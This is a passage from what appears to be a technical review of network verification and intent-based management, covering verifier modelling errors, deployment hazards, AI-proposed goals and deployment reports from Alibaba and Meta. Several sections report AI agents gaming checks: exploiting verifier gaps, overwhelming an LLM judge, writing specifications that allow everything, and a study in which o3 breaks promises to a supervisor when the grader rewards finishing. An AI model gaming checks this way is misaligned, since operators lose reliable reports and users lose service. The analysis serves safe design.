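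Suppose R3 is already leaking Provider A's route for 104.20.0.0/20, and the simulation includes Provider B as a router. One mined statement will be that traffic from Provider B to 104.20.0.0/20 passes through R2. When an engineer adds the missing tag on R3, the leak stops and this statement becomes false. The verifier reports a regression, and an agent told to avoid regressions may remove the tag.

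Someone therefore has to review the mined statements. Each pair of a router and a prefix yields a statement about whether traffic can get from the router to the prefix, so a network with 100 routers and 1,000 prefixes produces about 100,000 of them. Many will describe accidents of the current design that nobody required.

### One language model on both sides of the check

A language model can write the specification from the operator's request, as GPT-4 does in Clarify. If the same model also writes the configuration, the verifier only checks whether the model's two interpretations of the request agree, so it can't detect a mistake that appears in both.

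For example, a model might take "Never carry traffic between our two providers" to mean only that Provider A's routes must not reach Provider B. It tags those routes on R1, rejects them on R2 and writes the specification ¬FromA(r) for the link to Provider B. The verifier proves this property, but R1 still announces Provider B's routes to Provider A.

Let c be the event that the model misreads the request when writing the configuration, and s the event that it makes the same mistake in the specification. The error passes the check with probability

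P(c and s) = P(c) · P(s | c)

If the configuration and the specification each have a 5% chance of containing a misreading of the intent, and the two errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If one misunderstanding causes both errors, P(s | c), the probability that the specification is wrong given that the configuration is wrong, is close to 1. The chance that both are wrong is then close to 5%, and verification catches almost none of the misreadings. It still catches slips in the configuration that the specification does not repeat, such as a forgotten "additive" keyword.

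Using a second model may not make the errors independent. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 added missing features to a verifier. One was route reflection, in which a central router passes BGP routes to others in the same network. The agents initially compared routes in the order the published standard prescribes, but the router software they were supposed to model uses a different order. This evidence is indirect because it concerns knowledge of a protocol rather than the reading of a request, and because both models come from the same company.

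The agents corrected the order after seeing cases where their model gave the wrong route. For an operator's request, only the operator can provide comparable evidence.

### Routers that behave differently from the model

A verifier's model of a network can be inaccurate. Alibaba built Hoyan to verify the network that connects its data centres, and Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, compared Hoyan's predictions with the routes on real devices. Before the team corrected for differences between vendors, the predictions were less than 60% accurate for 79% of prefixes.

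One such difference concerns the command "remove-private-AS", which deletes AS numbers reserved for private use from a route's AS path. One vendor's routers delete all of them, while another's stop at the first number that is not private. Take a path in which 64512 and 64513 are private:

| | AS path |
|---|---|
| Before the command | 64512 64501 64513 |
| First vendor | 64501 |
| Second vendor | 64501 64513 |

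The second path is longer, so other routers may prefer a different route, and the error in the prediction spreads. To find its origin, Hoyan compares every attribute of a route at each router and looks for the first place where the prediction differs from the real network. This usually narrows the search to around ten lines of configuration. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the team corrected at most a few dozen differences.

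That accuracy applies only to situations that have occurred in Alibaba's network, because Hoyan has nothing to compare its other predictions with. The model also needs continual correction. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 more vendor differences, found as the network adopted new features. Hoyan now repeats the comparison every day, and experts investigate the mismatches. This requires collecting routes from every router, and gaps in that data can look like errors in the model.

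Most of Batfish's modelling errors came from router behaviour that vendors do not document. For example, a configuration may apply an undefined route map to a neighbour. The router might then accept all routes from that neighbour or none, and the manual doesn't specify which. Brown and colleagues rarely had trouble with differences between versions of the same router software.

The developers therefore build small test networks that run real router software and include deliberate deviations from the recommended settings. Every day, they compare the results with Batfish's. They also check Batfish's two methods of tracing packets against each other, which has exposed errors in complex features such as address translation. Modelling errors became much less common, but the tests cover only the deviations that engineers think of. Metha, a tool from 2021, generates configurations automatically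 and compares a verifier's results with those of real router software. Protogeros and colleagues cite it as evidence that even prominent verifiers contain modelling errors.

Researchers at Google still ran into many problems with Batfish. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried it on 1,500 configurations from their own network, and it could not process any of them because they used unsupported features. In a much smaller test with three routers in a row, Batfish processed the files but gave a wrong answer. The relevant lines were:

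```
interface Ethernet2
 ip address 100.64.0.1/31
 no switchport
```

Batfish accepted an address on an interface only after "no switchport" had turned the interface into a routed port. The address line came first in this configuration, so Batfish ignored it and reported that one router could not reach another. The real Arista software accepted the lines in this order, and all three routers could reach each other. This error caused a false alarm, but it could also hide a problem. If the address belonged to a link that leaked routes, Batfish would leave out the link and miss the leak.

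Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the control plane model with the vendors' own router software, running in containers on ordinary servers. The emulated routers exchange routes until their forwarding tables stop changing. Batfish then analyses these tables for all possible packets, as it would tables from its own simulation. Krentsel and colleagues call this "model-free verification", although the packet analysis still relies on a model.

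The approach captures each vendor's quirks and problems that arise when different vendors' routers interact. In Google's network, one vendor's routers sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement that crashed the routing software on another vendor's routers and caused a partial outage. A single general model of BGP would not predict such a crash.

Emulation needs more computing power than simulation, but less than it used to. Ye and colleagues cited $100 per hour to emulate one data centre, and they could not get suitable software from every vendor. In Krentsel and colleagues' tests, each Arista router needed half a processor core and one gigabyte of memory, so one large server could run 60 of them. A cluster of 17 machines ran 1,000. A copy of a 30-router part of Google's network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle on its routes. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues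 aim to emulate networks with no more resources than a simulator needs.

Limited coverage is a bigger drawback, because each run, like a Batfish simulation, covers only one situation. For a network with 40 links, testing every pair of failed links takes 780 runs. At three minutes each, these would take 39 hours one after another, and testing every group of three would take almost three weeks. Running several copies in parallel is faster but requires more servers. Minesweeper doesn't need these runs, but its answer depends on a model that may be wrong.

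Some configurations have more than one stable result, and timing determines which one occurs. Ye and colleagues describe a case from Alibaba's network with two routers, here called X and Y. Each learns a route to 10.0.1.0/24 from outside, and Y's has the higher local preference. The operators want both routers to use X's route, so they add a rule that gives X's route a higher "weight" when X announces it to Y. Weight takes priority over local preference.

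If X's outside route arrives first, X announces it to Y with the higher weight, and both routers use it. If Y's arrives first, Y announces its own route to X. X prefers this route because of its local preference and never announces its own, so the new rule has no effect. Let x be true if X uses its own outside route and y be true if Y does. The configuration requires

x = ¬y and y = ¬x

which has two solutions. Batfish controls the order in which its simulated routers exchange routes, so that users get the same answer every time. It can therefore report the intended result while the real network settles on the other one. In that case R(C) contains a behaviour that M(C) lacks. An emulator also gives one result per run, though repeated runs may reveal the other.

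**Correcting the model automatically.** Protogeros and colleagues try to keep the advantages of a model without writing it by hand. They compare the verifier's model with a trusted reference in many specific situations, and a coding agent corrects the model when the two disagree. For a situation e, let RT be the set of routes that the reference produces, and for each route r let r# be the corresponding variable in the model. A solver checks two formulas:

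- e ∧ ⋀(r = r#) for all r in RT must have a solution, so the model allows what the reference does.
- e ∧ ⋁(r ≠ r#) for r in RT must have no solution, so the model allows nothing else.

A failure of the first check undermines the verifier's guarantee, while a failure of the second alone can only cause false alarms.

Adding one feature cost between $19 and $42, and the finished models agreed with the reference in all of their 544 to 648 tests. The reference was Batfish for two of the three features, so the new models may have copied its errors, and real FRRouting software for the third. The method also assumes that each situation has only one stable result, which excludes cases like X and Y. One model passed all its tests but was too slow to be usable, as a query about 18 routers did not finish within 20 minutes.

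### From approved text to running devices

Even a perfect verifier checks only the text it receives. In many organisations, engineers type commands directly into the router, and Brown and colleagues note that the exact change may not exist until then. The verifier then has nothing to check, or checks a draft that differs from what the engineer enters.

Automatic installation avoids typing errors, but it can stop halfway. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who planned to change two routers and discovered with Batfish's help that the change needed ten. Ten routers, each with either its old or its new configuration, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The verifier has checked the final combination and perhaps the original, but not the 1,022 mixtures of old and new. Installing the change on one router at a time in a fixed order passes through only nine of these mixtures, which the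 software can check in advance. Those checks don't cover the mixtures that arise if a router rejects its update and the installation continues without it.

**A safe order that leaks.** Checking every intermediate configuration is not always enough, because routers keep routes that they processed under the old rules. The company's change of tag from 100:1 to 100:7 can therefore cause a leak even if R2 rejects both tags first. Suppose R3 now has the correct tagging rule, and both R1 and R3 continue to use stored routes until they ask Provider A to send them again, as some routers do after a change to an import rule. The update goes as follows:

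| Step | Change | Tags on Provider A's routes | Tags R2 rejects | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100:1 | 100:1 | No |
| 1 | R2 rejects both tags | 100:1 | 100:1 and 100:7 | No |
| 2 | R1 and R3 set the new tag | 100:1 on stored routes, 100:7 on new ones | 100:1 and 100:7 | No |
| 3 | R2 stops rejecting 100:1 | 100:1 on stored routes, 100:7 on new ones | 100:7 | Yes |
| 4 | R1 and R3 request the routes again | 100:7 | 100:7 | No |

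The configuration is correct after every step, so a verifier would approve it each time. Even Lightyear, whose proofs cover routers that are still exchanging routes, would approve it, because it assumes that each route has passed through the current filters. Between steps 3 and 4, however, R2 announces the stored routes to Provider B.

Swapping steps 3 and 4 prevents the leak. The installation software should also confirm that no route tagged 100:1 remains before R2 stops rejecting that tag. This check will detect a failed update on R3 in step 2 as well, since R3 will continue to use the old tag. The update will be slower and will put some additional load on the routers, which have to process all of Provider A's routes again.

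**Rules missing from the hardware.** A router's software computes the forwarding table and copies it to special memory built for fast address lookups. This memory has a fixed size. If it is full, a new route or ACL entry may appear in the configuration and in the software's table but be missing from the hardware that handles the packets. Krentsel and colleagues saw a hardware fault have the same effect on one of Google's routers. An emulated router runs the real software but does not reproduce this hardware, so it cannot reveal the problem. Operators can compare the number of entries with the available space before a change and send test packets afterwards, but a test packet reveals a missing entry only if the router would have used that entry to handle it.

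**Drift.** After a correct installation, D can move away from C again. Brown and colleagues report that changes outside the normal process are common in most networks. Many organisations, including some that already check every planned change, therefore run Batfish regularly on the configurations actually on the devices. With daily checks, a harmful edit can go unnoticed for up to 24 hours. More frequent checks shorten this period, and most organisations already collect the necessary files.

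### Measurements that miss the goal

Monitoring the live network can reveal errors that every earlier check missed. But monitoring tools have to measure something specific, and the measurement can look good while the goal fails:

| Goal | Measurement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays online if Provider A fails | The BGP connection to Provider B is up | R2 announces no routes over it |
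| No transit | No traffic flows from one provider to the other | R2 leaks a route, but Provider B currently prefers another |
| Applications respond quickly | Average load on a link over five minutes | 15 seconds at 100% and the rest at 40% average only 43% |
| Every site is online | At least 99% of sites are reachable | The same one of 100 sites is offline all year |

In the first two rows, the harm appears only when Provider A fails or Provider B's preferred route disappears. Monitoring R2's announcements to Provider B would reveal both faults earlier, if the operator also looks for the company's own prefix. For the other two goals, the operator can record the highest load as well as the average, and report each site separately.

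A configuration can send traffic to the right destinations and still cause congestion. Alibaba's Hoyan originally checked whether routes and packets reached their destinations, and Yuan and colleagues report that it prevented most incidents in which they didn't. Overloaded links then became one of the main types of incident caused by changes. A packet can reach its destination in the model even if the link it uses has no capacity left, so from 2020 the team added simulations of traffic load. Krentsel and colleagues describe a similar problem at Google, which a check of the final routes would have missed. Timers on two vendors' routers worked badly together, and after a major link failed, the network took so long to adapt that it suffered tens of minutes of severe congestion.

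Poor measurements are more dangerous when software acts on them, as in the inner loop that Clemm and colleagues describe. Suppose the software must keep packet loss on the company's internal links below 0.1%, and one customer's traffic is overloading them. The software could meet the target by adding an ACL that blocks this customer at the edge, because the blocked packets would never reach the internal links. It would then report success while the customer was offline. Measuring the traffic each customer sends and receives would expose the problem.

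## When an AI proposes the goals

In the last example, software met a packet-loss target by cutting off a customer, but a person had chosen the target. Parts of the mobile industry want software to choose targets as well. In a white paper by operators, equipment makers and universities, Mokh, De Domenico and colleagues (2025) describe giving generative AI "greater decision authority" in mobile networks as promising, with full autonomy as the eventual aim. An AI might then decide, from traffic data and energy bills, that the radio network should use a fifth less energy at night, and other software would work out how to achieve that.

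### Intent owners and intent handlers

Industry standards already describe how one system can give goals to another. ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2025) contains the rules of 3GPP, the partnership that specifies 4G and 5G. These rules distinguish a consumer, which states an intent, from a producer, which fulfils it. ETSI's *ISG ZSM PoC Final Report* (2024), on a trial with Huawei, Deutsche Telekom and China Telecom, calls these roles the intent owner and the intent handler.

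The owner can be a system rather than a person. According to *How do I deploy Intent in Autonomous Networks*, a guide from the telecoms industry association TM Forum, people use intents to tell an autonomous system what they require, and its subsystems use intents to pass requirements to each other. A handler can therefore become the owner of further intents. In the 3GPP standard's example, a customer wants a communication service for a group of vehicles. The provider turns this into a request for a network that supports 500 vehicles at once on a certain highway. The network operator then asks its equipment supplier for a certain coverage and throughput in an area.

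An intent contains targets, such as "handover failures below 2%", and contexts, which state when a target applies, such as "if the load is above 80%". (A handover passes a phone from one cell to another.) The standard warns against confusing the two. If an owner wants few link failures when the load exceeds 50% but does not mark the load condition as a context, the handler may treat it as a second target and try to raise the load above 50%.

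O-RAN, an open architecture for radio networks, adds another layer of control. An upper controller works on timescales longer than about one second and sends policies to a lower controller. According to *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the lower controller reacts within 10 milliseconds to one second and sends commands to the base stations. An AI in the upper controller can therefore change what thousands of cells do without sending a command to any of them.

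### From an energy goal to sleeping cells

Suppose the managers of a mobile operator want to use less energy at night. Their goal could pass through these steps:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Business goal | Use less energy at night |
| The AI's intent | From 1 to 5 am, cut radio energy use in the district by 20% and keep average throughput above 25 Mbps |
| The handler's policy | Let a cell sleep when its load is below 50% |
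| The lower controller's command | Switch off cells 2 and 3 in each sector of site 14 |

The AI's intent follows the 3GPP standard's description of energy saving, which mentions the hours from 1 to 5 am, a load threshold of 50%, and throughput and latency as examples of service targets. The savings can be large. ONF's *SMaRT 5G White Paper* (2023) considers a site with three sectors of three cells each. Putting two cells per sector to sleep for five hours gives 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 cell-hours of sleep per day. In the four-hour window here, those cells would sleep for 24 of the site's 36 cell-hours.

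The managers also expect that people can still call an ambulance from anywhere in the district. They did not mention it because nobody would want the opposite. The condition can get lost in three places.

The first is the AI's intent, which sets a limit on throughput but not on coverage. The standard describes coverage targets in a separate use case, so an AI that copies the energy example will not find a coverage target in it. ETSI's trial report does warn that saving energy may harm coverage.

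The handler might still protect emergency calls. 3GPP's energy-saving rules, reprinted in iTecSpec's *Specification level requirements*, distinguish cells that provide basic coverage from "capacity boosters", which may sleep if another cell covers the same area. A handler that follows this rule keeps the district covered even though nobody asked it to. But the rule depends on a record of which cells overlap. If the record wrongly marks the only cell that reaches a valley behind a hill as a booster, the valley loses its signal when that cell sleeps.

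Monitoring may then not reveal the loss. Suppose 980 phones get 30 Mbps each and 20 phones in the valley get 2 Mbps each, for an average of 29.44 Mbps. When the valley's cell goes to sleep, its 20 phones drop out of the statistics and the average rises to 30 Mbps. The AI receives a report that energy use has fallen and service has improved.

*Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (Bimo, Canaveras Galdon and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single target can affect a cell's settings. The example intent sets only one target, an energy efficiency above 800,000 bits per joule in one cell. In a simulation, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, raised efficiency 4%, from about 770,000 to 800,000 bits per joule, by lowering the transmit power from about 30 dBm (one watt) to about 11 dBm (13 milliwatts).

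The published results do not include coverage, but it can be roughly estimated. If the signal weakens with the 3.5th power of distance, a common assumption for built-up areas, the cell's range shrinks to about 29% of its original size and its area to about 8%. The 18 simulated phones were stationary, so none could move out of range.

### What verification of an AI's intent proves

Let S₁ be the behaviours that the AI's intent allows, S₂ those that the handler's policy allows and S₃ those that the final commands allow. If a verifier confirms every step and the devices behave as modelled, then

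R(D) ⊆ S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

This proves that the network does what the AI proposed, but the operator wanted R(D) ⊆ G, and G appears nowhere in the chain. A night when nobody in the valley can call an ambulance is in S₁ but not in G. More verification between the layers would not help, because each check is done assuming the layer above is correct. The valley is safe only if a lower layer happens to be stricter than the intent requires, as with the rule about boosters.

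Who proposes a goal affects what a successful check is evidence for, even if an AI's goals are no worse than a person's. People forget conditions too, and an AI with access to the operator's documents might forget fewer. But a person who makes a request can compare the specification with what they meant. When an AI proposes the goal, no person had a prior intention to check the specification against, so a reviewer has to compare it with everything the organisation cares about. An AI can also issue new intents every few minutes, which is too often for anyone to review them all carefully.

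Two features of these systems make omissions more harmful. First, handlers optimise, and the 3GPP standard is designed to leave them room to find the best solution. A handler that minimises energy will favour ways of meeting the AI's targets that sacrifice whatever those targets do not protect. Second, a handler tests whether it can fulfil an intent before accepting it. An intent with fewer conditions is easier to fulfil, so the version without emergency coverage is more likely to pass this feasibility check.

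In *LARGE*, a system for satellite networks described in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), language models write the reward function, the formula that scores a routing program during training and so defines its objective. They revise it after each simulation until the network delivers enough useful data. The results met this criterion, but different language models produced different trade-offs between data delivered, delay and route efficiency. An operator's choice of language model would therefore also affect how long users wait, probably without the operator realising it.

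### A narrow interface for goals

One reply is that an AI can do little harm if it may state only a few approved kinds of goal. Under the 3GPP standard, a handler can publish which targets it supports and which values they may take. The operator could let the AI set an energy target of up to 20%, for listed districts, between 1 and 5 am. The AI could not open a firewall or announce a route, and a simple program could reject any value outside the limits. In the last test by Bimo and colleagues, the agents reached the end of the permitted range for transmit power and gave up on the target. Such a limit protects coverage if someone chose it for that purpose.

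These limits work well against unusual or extreme goals, but they don't stop harmful goals that fall within them, such as the 20% intent for the district. Approved goals can also be harmful in combination. If a village on the border between two districts relies on cells from both, either district can save energy safely, but not both at once.

A narrow interface can remove a safeguard. Kryszkiewicz's *Apps tandem for scalable optimization of network energy efficiency* describes an O-RAN design in which an upper program can block cells from being switched off, for example those that provide basic coverage, and a lower program switches single cells on and off according to load. The paper identifies the interface between the two programs as the main problem, because it carries only the energy-saving goal and only in one direction. If the upper program fails to block the valley's cell, the lower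 one cannot send a warning back through that interface.

The narrowest interface is a menu from which the AI selects. Then the menu has to contain an acceptable option. Let K = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Li and colleagues write the chance of an acceptable choice as

P(acceptable) = P(K = 1) · P(acceptable | K = 1)

If every energy schedule on the menu leaves the valley uncovered, K is 0 and even a perfect AI chooses badly. The menu needs an entry such as "none of these, ask an engineer", and the AI has to choose it at the right time. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev, a system that makes such choices. When a list of service contracts had no suitable entry, Jev asked for new ones in 45 of 48 cases. When no feasible route existed for some traffic, it escalated in only 4 of 120 cases. Good results on one kind of menu are therefore weak evidence of good results on another.

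### Invariants that the AI cannot change

Another reply is to check every proposal against invariants that people have set independently of the AI. For emergency calls, let a(c) be 1 if cell c is on and 0 if it sleeps, and let N(x) be the cells that can carry an emergency call from location x. The invariant is

Σ a(c) over cells c in N(x) ≥ 1, for every location x with coverage before the change

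When two cells cover a location, either may sleep, but the valley's only cell has to stay on regardless of the AI's intent. Software could enforce this rule just before commands go to the base stations, much as VeriFlow checks forwarding rules before they reach switches. The same check works for the border village, as long as the check covers both districts.

Let I be the set of behaviours that the invariants allow. The network's behaviour now stays within S₁ ∩ I, which is an improvement because the people who wrote the invariants did not overlook what the AI overlooked. But the operator is safe only if S₁ ∩ I lies within G, and it may not for several reasons.

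N(x) comes from a coverage map, which can be wrong. The list of invariants can also be incomplete. For example, an old lift alarm may work with only one generation of mobile technology, so another cell that reaches the lift doesn't help if it uses a newer one. Some bad goals violate no invariant. If the AI saves energy in the same poor district every night, its residents always get the slowest service, even though each night may be acceptable on its own. Invariants can forbid particular outcomes, but they are a clumsy way to state priorities.

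It also matters that they are constraints and not just terms in a score. Suppose an AI maximises

energy saved in kWh − 2 · number of homes without coverage

Switching off a cell that saves 5 kWh and leaves two homes uncovered scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the AI switches it off. A higher penalty would change this decision, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh it. A rule that no home may lose coverage would rule out the switch-off however much energy it saved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning methods for radio networks, likewise notes that shaping the reward does not by itself guarantee that operational requirements are met, and describes methods that treat critical requirements as constraints.

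The choice of weights affects network performance. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) compares three trained versions of a program that decides how densely to pack data into a radio signal. The versions differed only in the weight given to robustness. With the weight at zero, the program used the radio spectrum more efficiently, but throughput fell.

Invariants protect the operator only if the AI can neither edit nor bypass them. Bilal and colleagues therefore separate the authority to draft a change from the authority to apply it, and require gates the agent cannot avoid. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation and argue that a system's authority should match what it can verify. It is less clear how well such arrangements work with language models.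 Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop.

The 3GPP standard requires handlers to detect conflicts between intents when they translate them, so an operator could express some invariants as permanent intents. If it kept a coverage intent in force for its whole area, the handler would detect that the AI's energy intent conflicts with it. People would still need to decide in advance that coverage takes priority.

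### Who checks what in 139 families of papers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a review of systems that interpret requests or make similar decisions in network control. They grouped the literature into 139 families, each covering one piece of work, and sorted the decisions into three kinds. In selection, the system picks from a list, such as approved sleep schedules. In generation, it writes something new, such as an energy intent or a configuration. In computation, a rule or solver calculates the answer, such as which cells can sleep without leaving a gap. Generation appears in 94 families, selection in 76 and computation in 67, and 83 families combine at least two.

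The review then recorded which component, if any, each paper names as responsible for two checks. One is feasibility, meaning whether the network can carry out all parts of a decision together. The other is whether the available options include an acceptable one. (The paper calls this "coverage", which has nothing to do with radio signals.) It also examined claims that a system is fast enough for a control loop or time budget:

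| | With a computation step (67 families) | Without one (72 families) |
|---|---|---|
| Name who checks feasibility | 45 | 23 |
| Name who checks the options | 11 | 2 |
| Claim to be fast enough | 28 | 22 |
| Support the claim with a matching measurement | 4 | 0 |

Li and colleagues warn that the counts in the first two rows can't be used to estimate how often systems lack these checks. Two language models classified 129 of the families again without seeing the original answers. Both found a check of the options in 43 families, whereas the published table lists 11. Judgments about whether a paper contains such a check evidently depend a lot on who reads it.

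The timing result is firmer. Only 4 of 50 claims had a measurement that matched the stated budget and covered the same part of the process. In a sample of 98 papers from a broader index, an estimated 6.5% had such support, with a margin of error wide enough to include the review's 2.9%. The missing measurements do not prove that the other 46 systems are too slow.

A test by the same team shows why the omission matters. They gave a routing system ten seconds to complete each change and let each decision take half a second. All 300 changes finished in time when they arrived one by one, but none did when requests arrived at about five per second. The system could make only two decisions per second, so the queue kept growing, and the median change took almost four minutes. In the energy example, a cell could stay asleep for that long after people need it.

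Li and colleagues also moved checks out of the AI. Jev had to place software on machines with limited capacity. It chose correctly in 29 of 120 cases when it checked its own work, and in 84 when the surrounding controller did the checking. The instructions and the way Jev received fresh data changed at the same time, so the checks may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers could write down all of a task's rules, an ordinary program met every condition in less than a millisecond. For such tasks, an AI is useful for interpreting the request, but there is little reason to let it judge feasibility.

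### Agents trained on verifier scores

So far the verifier has only checked finished work, but developers can also use its results to train an agent, by rewarding configurations that pass. This is attractive because a verifier can score millions of attempts without human help. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) already includes a verifier in the software that generates configurations, so the scores would be easy to collect.

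The danger is that training reinforces whatever passes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last part of the answer. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose two of four attempts are correct, one is wrong but has the right ending, and one fails the check. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first three attempts each get an advantage of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73, so training encourages the wrong answer as much as the correct ones. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing further from the task, so errors that the verifier misses can persist.

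Similar problems have appeared in less artificial settings. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent trained on a verifier's score learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that exploit a verifier's unstated assumptions about what a correct answer looks like, without interfering with the verifier.

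An agent that proposes its own goals can also raise its score by weakening them. Let V(C, S) be 1 if configuration C satisfies specification S and 0 otherwise. If people fix S, the agent can raise its score only by changing C, though it may exploit gaps in S. If the agent also writes S, it can choose a specification that allows everything, and then every configuration scores 1. This is a known concern in software verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained on scores from Dafny, a tool that proves programs correct. The total score turned out to be too coarse, and the researchers later counted specification changes and reward hacking separately from successful proofs.

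Training could also affect an agent's general aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to do what their grader rewards even when their developers want something else. This is hard to observe because both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

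They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. It broke the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so the main effect was that it became honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded. In a separate test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. OpenAI's o3 is an old model, and safety training might reduce the effect.

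None of these experiments involved a network, so applying them to network agents is an inference. An agent trained on a verifier's score could plausibly come to favour goals that are easy to verify, and maintain emergency coverage only where it expects a check. Its verifier scores would be excellent in either case. An operator could test for this by leaving some invariants out of the training and checking them only before installation. If the agent violates the withheld invariants much more often than the others, it has learned to pass the checks rather than achieve the goal. The test would miss an agent that guesses which invariants the operator has withheld.

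## What operators have reported from deployments

A few large companies have run intent-based systems in live networks for years, and the most detailed accounts come from the engineers who built the systems. These engineers have information that no outsider could collect, such as how long a change used to take. They also choose which cases to publish, and a company has little reason to write a paper about a system it abandoned.

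In most of these systems, an engineer writes the goal in a formal language and a compiler or solver calculates the configuration, with no language model involved. The accounts are therefore mainly evidence about what happens after someone has decided what a request means.

### Access rules at Alibaba

Alibaba's global network has ACLs on thousands of devices, and engineers change them constantly as services are added and removed. *Safely and Automatically Updating In-Network ACL Configurations with Intent Language* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2019) describes Jinjing, a system that calculates these changes and checks them for side effects.

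Configuration changes can easily cause side effects. In one example, an engineer wants to remove all ACLs from router D and moves its two deny rules to router A, where traffic enters. But D had applied these rules on only one of its interfaces. Matching packets that didn't pass through that interface could previously leave the network, and the rules on A now block them.

An engineer using Jinjing states which routers are involved, where ACLs may change, what should happen to the traffic and which of three operations to perform. The operation "check" tests a plan that the engineer has already written, "fix" repairs a faulty plan, and "generate" writes new ACLs. Suppose a company's guest network, 10.20.0.0/16, is connected to R1, and its accounting servers are connected to port eth3 of R2. To keep packets from guests away from the servers, the engineer could write:

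```
scope R1:*, R2:*
allow R1:*-in, R2:*-in
control R1:* -> R2:eth3-out isolate from 10.20.0.0/16
generate
```

Jinjing must leave all other traffic unchanged. The old network becomes part of the specification, as in Rela, so the engineer does not need to list everything that should stay the same.

Tian and colleagues report three uses in the live network:

| Task | By hand | With Jinjing |
|---|---|---|
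| Isolate a new service from a private subnet | 100 times as long | A plan within a minute |
| Move the ACLs of gateways in hundreds of "cells" from the incoming to the outgoing side | Several weeks, and the plan was wrong | Error found within a minute, correction within a few minutes |
| Move the ACLs off a layer of core routers, a change affecting 30% of all routers | Typically half a month of planning | A plan within a minute |

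The second case is the best evidence that Jinjing prevents errors. Experts had worked on the plan for weeks, but it would have blocked traffic inside many cells. Packets between routers in the same cell cross only the outgoing side of the gateways, so these ACLs had never applied to them.

Jinjing probably saves the most time on the first kind of task, which comes up hundreds of times a month. If each task takes an engineer 100 minutes, 300 tasks take 500 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for three people. However, the factor of 100 comes from a single comparison.

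Engineers still did several parts of the work themselves. For the gateways, they wrote the plan and had Jinjing correct it rather than generate a new one, because unfamiliar rules would have been harder to maintain. Engineers often write redundant rules because these are easier to understand, whereas Jinjing compresses its rules. They also have to maintain the data that Jinjing uses. Topology records were incomplete, and the data did not capture some implicit behaviours of different vendors' routers. Alibaba built an auditing tool to find such problems, which people then repair manually.

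Tian and colleagues give no error rate for Jinjing's use in the live network. They report three successes, which were selected for publication. Even if these were a random sample, they would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time.

Such tools have not become standard practice among cloud companies. In 2025, *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* reported, citing the Jinjing paper, that deploying one new intent in Alibaba's network took about a week. Engineers at another cloud company reported similar times. Most of the steps were manual, and many requests could arrive at once when the company added new devices.

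### Routing policy at Meta

Meta's Aura compiles routing policies for data centres, much as Propane does. In *Practical Intent-driven Routing Configuration Synthesis* (2023), Ramanathan, Zhang and colleagues report that during more than two years of partial deployment, Aura compiled policies for hundreds of thousands of switches every day. Engineers write the policies in a language called RPL. A policy might keep the prefixes of a group of racks within that group, or make traffic avoid switches that are out of service for maintenance ("drained").

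Aura differs from Propane mainly in how it handles change. Before Meta reconfigures a switch, it normally moves the traffic elsewhere, and an update takes up to 4.5 hours on average. Aura therefore installs several policies on each switch in advance. A community tag on a route determines which policy the switch applies to it, so engineers can often activate a different policy without reconfiguring anything.

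Ramanathan and colleagues replayed a year of Meta's policy changes in a simulation. With Propane, a median change would have required new configurations on about 47% of switches. With Aura, even changes at the 90th percentile affected only 2.1% of switches on average.

They also compare regions that use Aura with regions where engineers still write BGP configurations by hand:

| Measure | Without Aura | With Aura |
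|---|---|---|
| Average review time per policy | 8 days | 3.6 days |
| Longest review | About 108 days | About 47 days |
| Average time per revision | 3.2 days | 1.1 days |
| Adding backup routes through drained switches | Three engineers, 30 days | Less than an hour, with four lines of RPL |
| Supporting a new network layout | Up to 6 months | 3 weeks, one engineer |

Few deployment reports include this kind of comparison, but the regions were not chosen at random, so simpler policies in the Aura regions could explain part of the shorter review times.

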